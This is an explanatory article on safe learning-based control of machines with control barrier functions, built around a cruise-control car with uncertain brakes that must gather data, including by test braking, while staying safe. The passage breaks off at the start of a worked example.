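# Safe control of a system with unknown dynamics that must gather its own data

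## Staying safe while learning how a system responds

Safe learning-based control is a branch of control engineering for machines that must stay within fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle, even though their controllers lack an accurate model of how the machines respond to commands. Engineers can often correct the model with measurements from earlier trials. Without such measurements, the controller has to collect its own during operation. It then learns what a command does mainly by issuing it, before anyone can be sure that the command is safe.

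Engineers need data to deploy a machine safely, but they need to deploy it to get that data. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a car closing on a slower vehicle under adaptive cruise control, a system that holds a chosen speed and slows for traffic. The controller has only a rough estimate of how strongly the brakes act, because the load in the car changes their effect. It could measure that effect by braking briefly, with little downside while the gap is long. Once the gap is short, a weaker response than expected could end in a collision.

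### Keeping a margin above zero

Most of the theory covers systems whose motion obeys

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment), u is the command, and x' is the state's rate of change. This rule is the system's dynamics. The drift f(x) describes how the state changes with no command, and the input effect g(x) describes how strongly and in which direction commands change it. Many mechanical systems fit this form.

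The car model in the first version of the same paper, *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), has two state variables, the speed v and the gap z to the vehicle ahead. The command u is the force at the wheels, negative when the car brakes. Speed changes at the rate (u − R)/m, where m is the mass and R the rolling resistance. The vehicle ahead drives at a steady 14 m/s, so the gap changes at the rate 14 − v. The cruise control's target speed is 24 m/s.

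The system must stay within the safe set, which contains all states x with h(x) at least 0. The function h measures the safety margin. For the car, Castañeda and colleagues choose h = z − 1.8v, so the gap z must be at least the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds at speed v. At 24 m/s, that is 43.2 m.

In this theory, a system is safe if every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays in it, a property called forward invariance. This is stricter than obeying a limit at the present moment. A car 4 m behind a vehicle that is 10 m/s slower has not yet hit it, but would have to brake at 12.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than ordinary tyres allow. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, an October 2026 tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, makes the general point that some states satisfy every constraint and still lead unavoidably to a violation. A safe set has to exclude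 these states.

In the 1940s Nagumo proved when a system without commands has this property: the margin must not be falling at any point on the boundary of the set, where h = 0. A controller needs a condition that takes hold before the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if at every state some command achieves

h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

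The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = 0.5h, a margin of 40 m may shrink at up to 20 m/s, a margin of 2 m at up to 1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. Some earlier definitions required a command that stopped the margin from shrinking anywhere in the set, so the car could never use any of its spare distance. Ames and colleagues note that the newer, looser condition is both sufficient and necessary for safety when the safe set is closed and bounded with a regular boundary. In that case, if any control law can keep the system inside the set, h satisfies the condition for some α.

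A safety filter uses the condition to correct another controller. It takes the desired command u_des, which may come from a driver or from a program that pursues only the task, and at each instant solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Because the command enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. With a single condition and no limits on the command, the solution has an explicit formula.

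For example, suppose that the car has a mass of 1,500 kg, and ignore rolling resistance. At 24 m/s the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. Each kilonewton (kN) of braking slows the car by 0.67 m/s every second. Multiplied by the factor of 1.8 in h, this adds 1.2 m/s to h', the margin's rate of change. With u in kilonewtons, h' = −10 − 1.2u. Let α(h) = 0.5h, and let the desired command be a forward push of 1 kN.

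At a gap of 80 m, the margin is 36.8 m. The condition allows any force up to 7 kN forward, so the filter leaves the desired push of 1 kN unchanged. At 50 m, the margin is 6.8 m and the condition becomes −10 − 1.2u ≥ −3.4. Only braking forces of 5.5 kN or more satisfy it, so the filter replaces the push with 5.5 kN of braking, the closest command that satisfies the condition.

A filter is feasible at a state if at least one allowed command satisfies its condition. When the dynamics are known and commands have no limits, the definition of a control barrier function guarantees feasibility, but real actuators have limits. If these brakes delivered at most 5 kN, no allowed command would satisfy the condition at 50 m. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between actuator limits and the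 safety condition, and computes, for linear systems, the region of states in which such a filter is feasible. The conflict arises even with a perfect model, and an imperfect model adds a further problem.

### Predicting a response from few measurements

The figure of 1.2 m/s per kilonewton used above assumes that the car has a mass of 1,500 kg. If the loaded car's mass is really 2,000 kg, the true figure is 0.9. At the 50 m gap, 5.5 kN of braking then lets the margin shrink by 5.05 m/s, although the condition permits only 3.4. The filter has solved its problem correctly, but with the wrong mass. The 1,500 kg description is a nominal model, an approximate model of the dynamics that is available before operation.

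Control engineers had ways to handle uncertain dynamics safely long before they turned to machine learning. Robust control guards against the worst model error within an assumed range. Castañeda and colleagues observe that the system can violate its safety limits if this range is too narrow and becomes impractically cautious if it is too wide. Adaptive control adjusts the controller during operation, but it usually assumes a restrictive form for the error, which is hard to verify beforehand. Learning is attractive because measurements can set the size of the safety margin.

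For this, the controller can learn a single quantity instead of the whole dynamics. Castañeda and colleagues estimate Δ(x, u), the true rate of change of the margin minus the rate that the nominal model predicts. For the loaded car, Δ = 0.3u, so 5.5 kN of braking changes that rate by 1.65 m/s less than the model predicts. Δ is one number at each state and command, however many state variables the system has, and it contains all the model error that affects the barrier condition.

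To estimate it they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every point. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(p, q), which sets how closely the function's values at two points p and q should resemble each other. Here a point is a state together with a command. Given N noisy measurements, listed in a vector y, the prediction and its variance at a new point p are

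μ(p) = k_pᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(p) = k(p, p) − k_pᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k_p.

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k_p holds those between p and each measured point, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of past readings, with more weight on measurements at points similar to p. The variance is k(p, p) before any data is gathered, and each measurement near p lowers it.

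For a fixed kernel, the standard deviation in the second formula depends only on which states and commands the controller has tried, not on the readings y. The controller can therefore calculate in advance how much a particular test would reduce it.

Castañeda and colleagues also build the known structure of Δ into the kernel. Since Δ is the sum of an error in the drift and an error in the input effect multiplied by u, they use one kernel for each part. When the command is a single number, the combined kernel is k₁(x, x₂) + u·u₂·k₂(x, x₂), where x and x₂ are the two states and u and u₂ the two commands. The second term vanishes when u is zero, so measurements taken while the car coasts give no information about the brakes, however many the controller collects. To learn the input effect, the controller needs excitation, which means varying the commands enough to measure how the system responds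 to them.

A prediction with a standard deviation is not yet a guarantee. That takes an error bound, the claim that

|Δ(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β σ(x, u)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen risk. The theorem that Castañeda and colleagues use makes this claim for all states, all commands and every number of measurements at once. A weaker bound, with 99% confidence at each separate instant, could fail once a second on average in a controller that acts a hundred times a second. The multiplier β grows with the demanded confidence, with the number of measurements and with an assumed limit on how irregular Δ can be, and the whole bound is only as good as that assumption and the choice of kernel.

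### How uncertainty can rule out every command

The robust safety filter puts the lowest plausible rate of change in place of the unknown true one. If h'_nom is the rate under the nominal model, a command passes when

h'_nom(x, u) + μ(x, u) − β σ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The first two terms are the predicted change in the margin, and the third is the allowance for error. While the error bound holds, any command that passes also satisfies the true barrier condition. The prediction μ is linear in the command u apart from a constant, and σ is the length of a vector that depends on u in the same way, so the filter becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast to solve. However, the definition of a barrier function no longer guarantees that at least one command passes.

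The loaded car example shows why. Suppose the controller knows the drift exactly, has no measurements yet, and assigns the brake effect a standard deviation of s_b, in m/s per kilonewton. A braking force F then has a predicted benefit of 1.2F and an error allowance of β·s_b·F. At the 50 m gap, the condition becomes (1.2 − β·s_b)F ≥ 6.6.

| β·s_b (m/s per kN) | Least braking force that passes at 50 m |
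|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 kN |
| 0.3 | 7.3 kN |
| 0.6 | 11 kN |
| 0.9 | 22 kN |
| 1.2 or more | none |

An allowance of 0.3 is just enough to cover the 2,000 kg car. At 0.9, the filter requires a force that would slow the 1,500 kg car by almost 15 m/s², which is beyond the grip of its tyres. From 1.2 upwards, each extra kilonewton adds at least as much uncertainty as predicted benefit, so braking harder cannot help. Coasting and accelerating also fail because the gap is already closing too fast. The controller therefore has no command it can certify, even though the brakes may be adequate.

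The filter can become infeasible without warning. Suppose β = 2 and s_b = 0.8, so their product is 1.6, well within the last row. (β = 2 is for illustration; the theorem gives much larger values.) At a gap of 80 m, the forward push of 1 kN still passes because the margin is large. If the car then coasts at 24 m/s, coasting remains permissible until the gap reaches 63.2 m, which takes less than two seconds. After that, no command passes. The filter was feasible throughout the approach but still let the car reach a state where it was infeasible. Preventing this requires recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter is feasible now, it stays feasible at all later times.

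A single test could have prevented this. Suppose the controller brakes with 2 kN at 80 m and measures the margin's rate of change with a noise of 0.2 m/s. Suppose also that the reading is exact and that the brake effect is the same at every speed and gap. The formulas then lower s_b from 0.8 to about 0.1 and move the predicted brake effect from 1.2 to about 0.9. At 50 m, a braking force of about 9.3 kN now satisfies the robust condition. With exact knowledge of the brakes, 7.3 kN would have been enough, so the remaining uncertainty makes the ride less comfortable but no longer unsafe. The test has to come early, because the robust condition admits 2 kN of braking at 80 m, even under the pessimistic estimate, but rejects it at 50 m.

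The idea that a command both steers a system and probes it goes back to Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960), which introduced the name dual control and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal controller of this kind. In later terminology, described in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), a command has a dual effect if it changes the uncertainty left in the controller's estimate, as the 2 kN test does but coasting does not. Computing the optimal dual controller is intractable in general, according to *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), and *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the name has come to cover approximate methods too.

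### The problem without recorded trajectories

Castañeda and colleagues pose their problem without a prior dataset, that is, without states, commands and responses recorded from the real system before the controller starts. Given a safe set and a nominal model, they seek a data-collection strategy and a control law that together make the safe set forward invariant for the real system with probability at least 1 − δ.

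Staying safe while learning is hard because the measurements determine whether the filter can produce a command, and the filter's commands determine which measurements the controller gets. A filter that follows the driver's wishes on an open road collects data about gentle acceleration, which is of little use for predicting how the car brakes. In earlier work, the same group had found conditions under which a given dataset keeps the filter feasible at a given state. Checking those conditions could reveal a gap in the data but not fill it, and the filter could still steer the system into a region with too few measurements. The 2022 paper uses the check to trigger new measurements.

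The controller can operate without recorded trajectories, but it still relies on substantial prior knowledge. The largest assumption is that the barrier function h is valid for the real system, whose dynamics nobody knows exactly. If h is valid, some control law can keep the system safe, and the controller only has to find that law's commands. In their simulations, Castañeda and colleagues derive h from the nominal model. They argue that this is reasonable for a class of systems in which engineers know how directly commands act on the margin.

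The method requires h' to depend on the command at every state, and a designer has to know enough physics to choose an h that meets this requirement. If the car's designers had chosen a fixed minimum distance, h = z − 40, the braking force would not appear in h', because braking changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards. Including the term −1.8v in h makes the braking force appear in h'.

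The error bound also assumes that the unknown parts of Δ are smooth. They must belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that the kernel defines, and there must be a known limit on their norm, which measures how sharply they vary. The measurement noise must also be bounded. With no data at the start, these assumptions have to come from judgement about the machine.

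The guarantee in Castañeda and colleagues' first version also requires that, at the initial state, the controller already has a direction of command whose predicted benefit outweighs its uncertainty. A good nominal model can supply that direction. So can a small set of measurements near the starting point, but the method then relies on a little prior data. The loaded car with a product of 1.6 would not meet the condition at any gap, even though it could safely make its test at 80 m.

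Other methods relax some of these requirements. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* presents a method that needs neither a nominal model nor a backup controller already known to be safe, though it still requires a control barrier function and the assumption about the function family. In this literature, the nominal model may be poor or simply zero, but the barrier function and the smoothness assumption have proved harder to remove.

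Most research on learning and control addresses an easier problem, offline learning, in which engineers collect data and fit a model before the controller starts operating. Schoellig and colleagues concentrate on this approach in their tutorial, which reviews ten years of conference sessions with 182 papers. They call online dual control, which trades off a performance objective against an information objective, a central challenge. They also list continual online learning and active exploration of poorly understood parts of a system as directions that the tutorial does not treat in detail.

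Castañeda and colleagues point out that even many methods with statistical guarantees assume that only the drift is uncertain and that the input effect is known, which rules out a car with uncertain brakes. Most methods that allow for an uncertain input effect need data that cover the system's behaviour thoroughly. Collecting such data means driving the machine with many different commands, some of which may be unsafe.

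## What a log of past operation can and cannot show

In offline learning, the controller depends on a dataset, or log, that engineers recorded before putting the controller in charge. Wherever the log has a gap, the controller has to rely on assumptions. Even a long log can have large gaps if the commands in it hardly vary.

### A hundred readings at full throttle

Suppose that near one state the safety margin changes at the rate y = a + b·u, where a is the drift's contribution, b is the input effect, and the command u runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Before seeing any data, we treat a and b as independent, each with variance 1. Each reading of y has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The log holds 100 readings, all at u = 1.

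Every one of these readings measures the sum a + b. None of them measures a − b, the response to full braking. The sum and the difference both start with variance 2, and they are uncorrelated because a and b have equal variances, so learning the sum reveals nothing about the difference. In this kind of regression, each reading adds 1/0.1² = 100 to the inverse of the variance, which gives

variance of a + b = 1/(1/2 + 100 × 100) ≈ 0.0001,

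variance of a − b = 2.

Since b is half of (a + b) − (a − b), its variance is a quarter of the two variances added together:

variance of b = (0.0001 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.5.

The standard deviation of b is therefore 0.71. More readings at full throttle would reduce the 0.0001 but not the 2, so they cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.71. The fall from 1 to 0.71 is of little use for safety, because the predicted response to full braking still has a standard deviation of 1.41, the same as before the log.

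One reading at u = −1 measures a − b directly and cuts the variance of a − b from 2 to 1/(1/2 + 100) ≈ 0.01. The variance of b drops to (0.0001 + 0.01)/4 ≈ 0.0025, a standard deviation of about 0.05. In the robust safety filter, braking harder helps only if the predicted effect per unit of command exceeds β times the standard deviation of b. With β = 2, that threshold falls from 1.4 for the throttle log to 0.1 once the log includes the braking reading.

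The log could have narrowed down the response to full braking even if the driver had never braked. If half of the 100 readings had come at u = 0.8 and half at u = 1, the standard deviation of b would be about 0.1, and that of the predicted response to full braking about 0.19. But this works only because a single number b covers both throttle and brakes. In a real car they are separate mechanisms, so varying the throttle would not reveal worn brake pads.

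Like the throttle log, logs of ordinary operation tend to lack the commands needed to keep the system safe, because a controller designed only for performance often doesn't issue them.

The response also varies from state to state, so a reading is less informative about states farther from where it was taken. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020) quantify this in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*. They assume noise-free data and known Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g, which limit how quickly the nominal model's errors in the drift and the input effect can change with the state. A reading taken with command u at a distance r from the present state then determines the model's error for that command to within (L_f + L_g|u|)·r. If both constants are 0.1, readings at u = 1 and u = −1 determine a + b and a − b to within 0.2r each, and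 therefore b to within 0.2r. The uncertainty in b is then 0.2 at one unit from the data and 2 at ten units.

The filter of Taylor and colleagues accepts a command only if it is safe under every model error consistent with the log. They show that if a command consists of m numbers, m + 1 suitably different commands in the log keep this set of errors bounded at every state, so a car whose command is a single number needs two. They also prove that the filter has no command to accept exactly when some model that fits the log gives the command no effect on the safety margin and has a drift that violates the safety condition by itself. A useful log rules out every such model in the states where the machine will operate.

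### A controller from one recorded run

If engineers know more about the form of the dynamics, a short log can be enough for a whole region of states. Such a log must usually satisfy persistency of excitation, meaning that the recorded commands vary enough for the trajectory to capture how the system behaves. In practice, engineers check this by testing the rank of a matrix built from the data. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) uses a rank condition of this kind to design safe controllers from a single trajectory.

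The simplest case is a linear system that moves in discrete steps, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with both matrices unknown. The columns of X₀ are the recorded states, the columns of U₀ are the commands, and the columns of X₁ are the states one step later. If X₀ has full row rank, meaning that no state variable's record is a linear combination of the others, there is a matrix Q for which X₀Q is the identity. Under the control law u = U₀Qx, the system then follows x⁺ = X₁Qx, so the designer can predict the controlled system's behavior without estimating A or B.

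With one state variable, Q is a set of weights on recorded steps. Suppose two steps both start at x = 1, and the system moves to 1.2 under the command 0 and to 0.7 under the command −1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the control law u = −0.8x and a next state of 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.8, so the state shrinks by a fifth at each step. Other weights that add up to 1 give other control laws.

Full rank in X₀ guarantees that some Q exists, but not that there is more than one controller to choose from. Suppose an existing controller u = K₀x produced the whole log. Then U₀ = K₀X₀, and U₀Q = K₀ for every possible Q. However long the log is, the method can only return the old controller, so if that controller was unsafe, the method cannot find a safe replacement. To represent every linear control law, the commands and states stacked together must have full row rank, which requires commands that do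 not simply follow the state. The throttle log fails for the same reason, since its commands always follow a fixed rule.

The safety proof uses a barrier certificate, which is a barrier function with its sign reversed. Its value is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state if the value never rises along a trajectory. Wooding and Lavaei relax this condition with k-inductive certificates, which let the value rise by up to ε in a single step as long as it is no higher after k steps than before them. If the value is at most γ on the starting states and at least λ on the unsafe ones, the system is safe when λ > γ + (k − 1)ε. For a simulated electrical circuit, they found a certificate from 30 samples with k = 3, γ = 1.41 and ε = 0.24. Its value can reach at most 1.89, which is below the λ of 2.18. They found no certificate with k = 1.

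For nonlinear systems, the designer also supplies a dictionary, a list of terms such as sin(x₃) or x₁² that must include every term in the true dynamics but may also contain irrelevant ones. A simulated car with three state variables needed 50 samples and a dictionary of seven terms, two of them superfluous. An earlier method that relied on independent samples used about 60,000 of them on a system with two state variables. Wooding and Lavaei put their own method's minimum for that system at three time steps. Their method needs so little data because it assumes noise-free measurements and a complete dictionary. The simulated car also has a separate command for each state variable, which lets the controller cancel the nonlinear terms.

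Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, allow for bounded disturbances and keep the nonlinear terms in the safety proof instead of cancelling them or replacing them with a worst-case bound. Their method also needs a dictionary and a rank condition, which they check numerically after collecting the data. On a simulated robot arm with a soft joint, 80 samples certified a safe set 5.3 times as wide as the one a worst-case bound gave with the same data. The controller and the proof came from the log, but the shape of the safe set came from a linear model of the arm.

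Disturbances make safety harder to certify because they corrupt the log and later act on the machine in operation. In another example from the same paper, a box of safe states could be certified with a half-width of 1.78 when the disturbance was at most 0.005 per step, and 1.37 when it was at most 0.01. At 0.03, none of the optimisation programs produced a certificate.

### Learning the barrier function from demonstrations

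In all of these methods, the designer specifies which region should be safe and uses the log to learn how the machine responds. Recordings of skilled operators can also help specify that region. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn the barrier function h from safe trajectories, but they assume the dynamics are known.

Their method draws a small ball around each recorded state and takes the union of the balls as the region that the demonstrations cover. It then adds a thin layer around this region. Training requires h to be positive at the recorded states, negative at sample points in the layer, and consistent with the barrier condition when the expert's recorded command is applied. The sample points require no demonstrations because a computer can generate them on a grid. States in the layer may be safe, but the method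 treats them as unsafe because no expert went there.

A limit on how fast h can change extends conditions checked at separate points to the space between them. If h is at most −0.2 at every sample point in the layer and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then spacing the points closer than 0.1 apart ensures that h is negative throughout the layer. A similar argument covers the barrier condition between the recorded states. An engineer can verify all this before the controller runs, but the certificate holds only near the data, and the close spacing can require many points. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 over a unit range takes about 10 points for one state variable and about 10,000 for four.

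Demonstrations include the expert's command at each state, which a list of safe states lacks. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) notes that this command shows that a safe action exists at that state, so a suitable barrier function and command can be expected to exist as well. Using only the expert's command in training may be overcautious, though, because other commands might have been even safer.

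Without a known model, a method needs more from its data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a barrier function and its safe set using only recorded one-step responses, with several commands tried at the same state where possible. It uses a known Lipschitz constant to bound the responses at nearby states and commands. An expert who always acts sensibly does not produce such a dataset, so someone has to return the machine to the same state and try commands that no expert would choose.

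### Staying close to familiar states

A less demanding use of demonstrations is to keep the machine in states that the demonstrations visited. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) builds such a filter for machines whose only observations are camera images. One neural network compresses each image into a few numbers that serve as the state, and others learn the state's drift and the effect of the input on it. Another network, trained to be positive at demonstrated states and negative elsewhere, acts as the barrier function. The filter then solves the usual quadratic program.

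The dataset contains no failures, so the method has to create its own negative examples. It starts from a demonstrated state, draws random commands and keeps those that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to give. It then uses the learned dynamics to predict the state one time step after each of these commands, and treats the predicted states as negative examples.

The filter worked well in simulation. A robot heading straight for its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision with an obstacle or outside its room, and the filter reduced this to 0.28%. For a car told to drive straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angle turns, the filter reduced the time in contact with the walls from 81% to 1.56%. A simpler filter that rejected commands unlikely under the demonstrations reached 2.48% for the robot and 8.78% for the car at its strictest setting, and it interfered with the commands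 more. A third filter, which avoided commands with uncertain predictions, barely helped, with 42.9% and 78.6% at best. The comparison puts both alternatives at some disadvantage, because they let the original command through whenever none of 200 random candidates met their threshold.

These results come without a guarantee. Training enforces the barrier conditions only at individual points, and Castañeda and colleagues state that their filter does not provably keep the system near its data. Even if it did, the system would be safe only if the demonstrations were safe and contained no states from which failure was already unavoidable. A clip that ends half a second before a crash contains no collision, but it teaches the filter that states just before a crash are safe. Whoever supplies the demonstrations is responsible for leaving such clips out.

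### What engineers can settle before deployment

With offline learning, an engineer can check the rank of the data matrix, the spacing of the demonstrations or the standard deviation of the brake effect while the machine stands still. If a check fails, the engineer has to collect more data. An online controller may detect the same gap while the machine is travelling at 24 m/s. Offline calculations can also take hours, whereas a safety filter has to finish its calculations many times a second.

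A good log can also remove the need for risky tests during operation. In a simulation by Castañeda and colleagues, a car that started with an informative dataset stayed safe without any test braking.

Engineers can also test a finished control law against the uncertainty that the log leaves. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, do this for processes on which experiments are slow and expensive, such as a vertical farm. They start with a physical model and a probability distribution over its unknown parameters, and update this distribution with past inputs and outputs. They draw many plausible versions of the system from the updated distribution, each with its own future disturbances. They then simulate the control law on each version and count how often it breaks the limits.

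If the true probability of a violation were 5% or more, 90 independent simulations would all succeed less than 1% of the time, so 90 successes are strong evidence that the risk is below 5%. But the simulations cover only systems that the chosen model can describe, and a farm with an effect missing from the model could behave worse than any of the simulated ones.

Lefringhausen and colleagues also describe a version that continues after deployment, updating the distribution as new measurements arrive and then recomputing the control inputs. Many practical systems will probably use a log to make the first hours safe, then improve on it with further measurements.

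### The risk of collecting the log

A good log helps only if someone was able to collect it. Taylor and colleagues observe that collecting a nearly complete record of how commands affect the state can be prohibitively expensive or can damage the system. Offline learning therefore still faces the circular problem of needing data on commands before anyone knows which of them are safe, but at an earlier stage, when the log is collected.

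Modares and colleagues, for example, designed a controller that keeps the motor speed of an arm within its limit of 1.40 rad/s. But the log they used to design it came from random torques of up to 30 N·m, and a single step at the maximum torque changes the motor speed by about 6.5 rad/s, more than four times the limit. In their experiments with disturbances, they drew each state variable at random between −3 and 3, although the largest box they could certify had a half-width of 1.78, so about four in five of the sampled states would lie outside it. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a real arm with the same limits, the experiment used to prove the controller safe would have exceeded those limits.

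The dataset for the robot navigation task also leaves out the unsafe runs made while collecting it. Castañeda and colleagues generated its 5,000 demonstrations in simulation, using random commands, and kept a run only if the robot neither hit the obstacle nor left the room. Collecting the data this way on a real robot would have meant physically carrying out the rejected runs too.

Sometimes an operator can test a risky command where a bad result does no harm. A test driver can brake hard on an empty track, then use the log to predict how the car will brake on a busy road. This works if the brakes respond on the road as they did on the track, with the same load, temperature and surface. It is less useful for an aircraft, which has few places where a wrong command is harmless, or for a machine whose behaviour changes after the test.

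Taylor and colleagues' filter requires less data because it does not need a full description of the input effect. It still needs dense coverage of the states and targeted variation in the commands, and the engineers have to arrange both before they know which states the machine will reach. A controller that collects its own data can be more selective, because it can measure its present state and predict which command direction it is likely to need next. The car may need only a single reading at u = −1, taken while the gap ahead is still long. However, the experiment itself carries risk, and the car has to run it with passengers on board.

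## A car that tests its brakes before it needs them

Castañeda and colleagues let the cruise control drive the car freely within the limits of the safety filter. The controller uses the data gathered so far to calculate how close its estimate of the brakes' effect is to becoming too uncertain to rely on. Just before that point, the car brakes briefly, measures the response and carries on.

Castañeda and colleagues built the algorithm on their feasibility check for a fixed dataset, which appeared in a 2021 conference paper. In the first version, from August 2022, they added the test braking and tried it on the cruise-control model. A September 2023 revision added "Recursively Feasible" to the title, stated recursive feasibility as a separate theorem and included a simulation of a vehicle that steers as well as brakes. The latest version, from September 2024, still reports two simulations and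 no physical experiment.

### Learning one error instead of every response

A complete model of a machine with n state variables and m commands contains n(m + 1) unknown functions, because each state variable has its own drift and its own response to each command. The error in the predicted rate of change of the margin, Δ, has only m + 1 parts, one for the drift and one for each command. Learning Δ instead of the complete model therefore requires two functions instead of four for the car, and three instead of twelve for a vehicle with four state variables and two commands.

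The kernel from the first section, k₁(x, x₂) + u·u₂·k₂(x, x₂), keeps the prediction of Δ linear in the command. A Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each reading. Let c_j be the weight of reading j, which the controller took at state x_j with command u_j. Inserting the kernel gives

μ(x, u) = Σ c_j k₁(x, x_j) + u · Σ c_j u_j k₂(x, x_j).

Neither sum contains the new command u, so at any state the prediction is a straight line in u. The first sum estimates the error in the drift, and the second estimates the error in the input effect. With several commands, each has its own kernel and sum. The same substitution makes the variance quadratic in u.

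A general-purpose kernel that treated state and command as a single point would lose this structure. The predicted effect of braking could rise, fall and rise again as the force increased, and the commands that satisfy the safety condition could form separate intervals. A solver that found the best command in one interval could miss a better one in another.

Adding the nominal model to the learned correction gives a predicted rate of change â + wᵀu for the margin, where â is the estimated contribution of the drift and the vector w holds the estimated effect of each command. The variance is (1, u)ᵀ Σ (1, u), where the matrix Σ depends on the state and on the data. The robust safety condition becomes

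β ‖Σ^(1/2) (1, u)‖ ≤ â + α(h) + wᵀu.

The right side is linear in u, and the left side is the length of a vector that is linear in u. The points (v, t) with ‖v‖ ≤ t form a cone, which gives the second-order cone program its name. The filter's objective is to minimise the distance from the desired command, and the program puts this in the same form by minimising a number t subject to ‖u − u_des‖ ≤ t.

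### When a strong enough command will pass

Suppose the controller issues a command of size r in a direction e, where e is a vector of length 1. For the car, e is either +1 or −1. Each extra unit of r adds wᵀe to the predicted rate of change. For large r, it also adds about β√(eᵀΣ_u e) to the error allowance, where Σ_u is the block of Σ that describes uncertainty about the commands' effects. If the benefit grows faster than the allowance, a strong enough command in that direction passes, whatever the drift is doing. Squaring both rates turns the comparison into

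eᵀ (β²Σ_u − wwᵀ) e < 0.

A direction satisfying this exists if and only if the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix β²Σ_u − wwᵀ is negative. The safe direction is the eigenvector of λ, with its sign chosen so that the predicted effect on the margin is positive. The matrix has at most one negative eigenvalue because wwᵀ has rank one.

With a single command, the matrix is a number, λ = β²s_b² − w², where s_b is the standard deviation of the command's effect. The test then requires the estimated effect to be more than β standard deviations from zero.

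The regression example from the previous section shows how much one well-chosen reading can change λ. Let the true drift contribution be a = 0 and the input effect be b = −1, so that full throttle shrinks the margin and full braking widens it. Let β = 2, and suppose each reading happens to equal the true value. After 100 readings at full throttle, the estimate of a + b is close to −1, but these readings can't separate a from b, so the regression assigns −0.5 to each. The variance of b is 0.5, and λ = 4 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.75. A single reading at full braking then moves the estimate of b to almost −1 and cuts its standard deviation to 0.05, which lowers λ to about −0.98.

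With two commands, the safe direction may not be the one with the largest expected effect. Suppose a vehicle can avoid an obstacle by steering or braking. The controller estimates that a unit of steering adds 1 to the margin's rate of change, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that a unit of braking adds 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 2, steering by itself fails the test because its expected effect of 1 is less than two standard deviations, or 1.6. Braking passes because 0.5 is more than 0.2. The matrix has the rows (1.56, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.21), and its smallest eigenvalue is −0.34. The safe direction is (0.25, 0.97), which is almost entirely braking.

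A filter can be feasible even when λ is positive, as it is for the loaded car from the first section. Before the car has any data, its predicted brake effect is 1.2 m/s per kilonewton and its error allowance is 1.6, so λ = 2.56 − 1.44 = 1.12. At a gap of 80 m and a speed of 24 m/s, the filter allows every force from a 3 kN push to 21 kN of braking. This range narrows as the gap shrinks and is empty below 63.2 m.

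Castañeda and colleagues prove an exact condition for feasibility that distinguishes these situations. When λ is negative, the set of commands that pass the filter extends without limit in the safe direction. When λ is positive, the set is bounded, and it may be empty or become empty as the machine moves. They therefore base the algorithm on λ, although a positive λ does not by itself make the filter infeasible. The 2 kN test in the first section lowers the loaded car's λ to −0.78. From then on, some braking force passes the filter at every gap, provided the brakes can deliver it.

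### From the test to an algorithm

The controller repeats three steps:

1. It reads the state and computes λ from the current dataset.
2. If λ is below a threshold −ε, slightly less than zero, it applies the filter's command. Otherwise it applies a command along the safe direction.
3. If λ has reached the threshold, or if a fixed period has passed, it measures Δ and adds the reading to the dataset.

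The readings that λ triggers are event-triggered measurements, which the controller takes when a computed condition is met. It takes them as a precaution, while it still has a safe direction. The periodic readings instead improve the model of ordinary driving, so that the filter can follow the desired command more closely.

An earlier event-triggered method tried to improve the model's accuracy overall. Castañeda and colleagues test only the safe direction, so the car never has to learn, for example, exactly how it responds to full throttle. In any such scheme, the dataset keeps growing. Updating the calculation for one new reading takes on the order of N² operations when there are already N readings. On a long journey, the controller may have to discard old data to keep up.

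This example shows how a change of speed triggers a test. The loaded car sets out at 20 m/s with one reading in its dataset, from a 2 kN braking test at that speed. The drift is known, but the brake effect may vary with speed. The kernel gives the effects at two speeds d m/s apart a correlation of exp(−d²/50). The example uses β = 2 and ε = 0.05 and omits the periodic readings.

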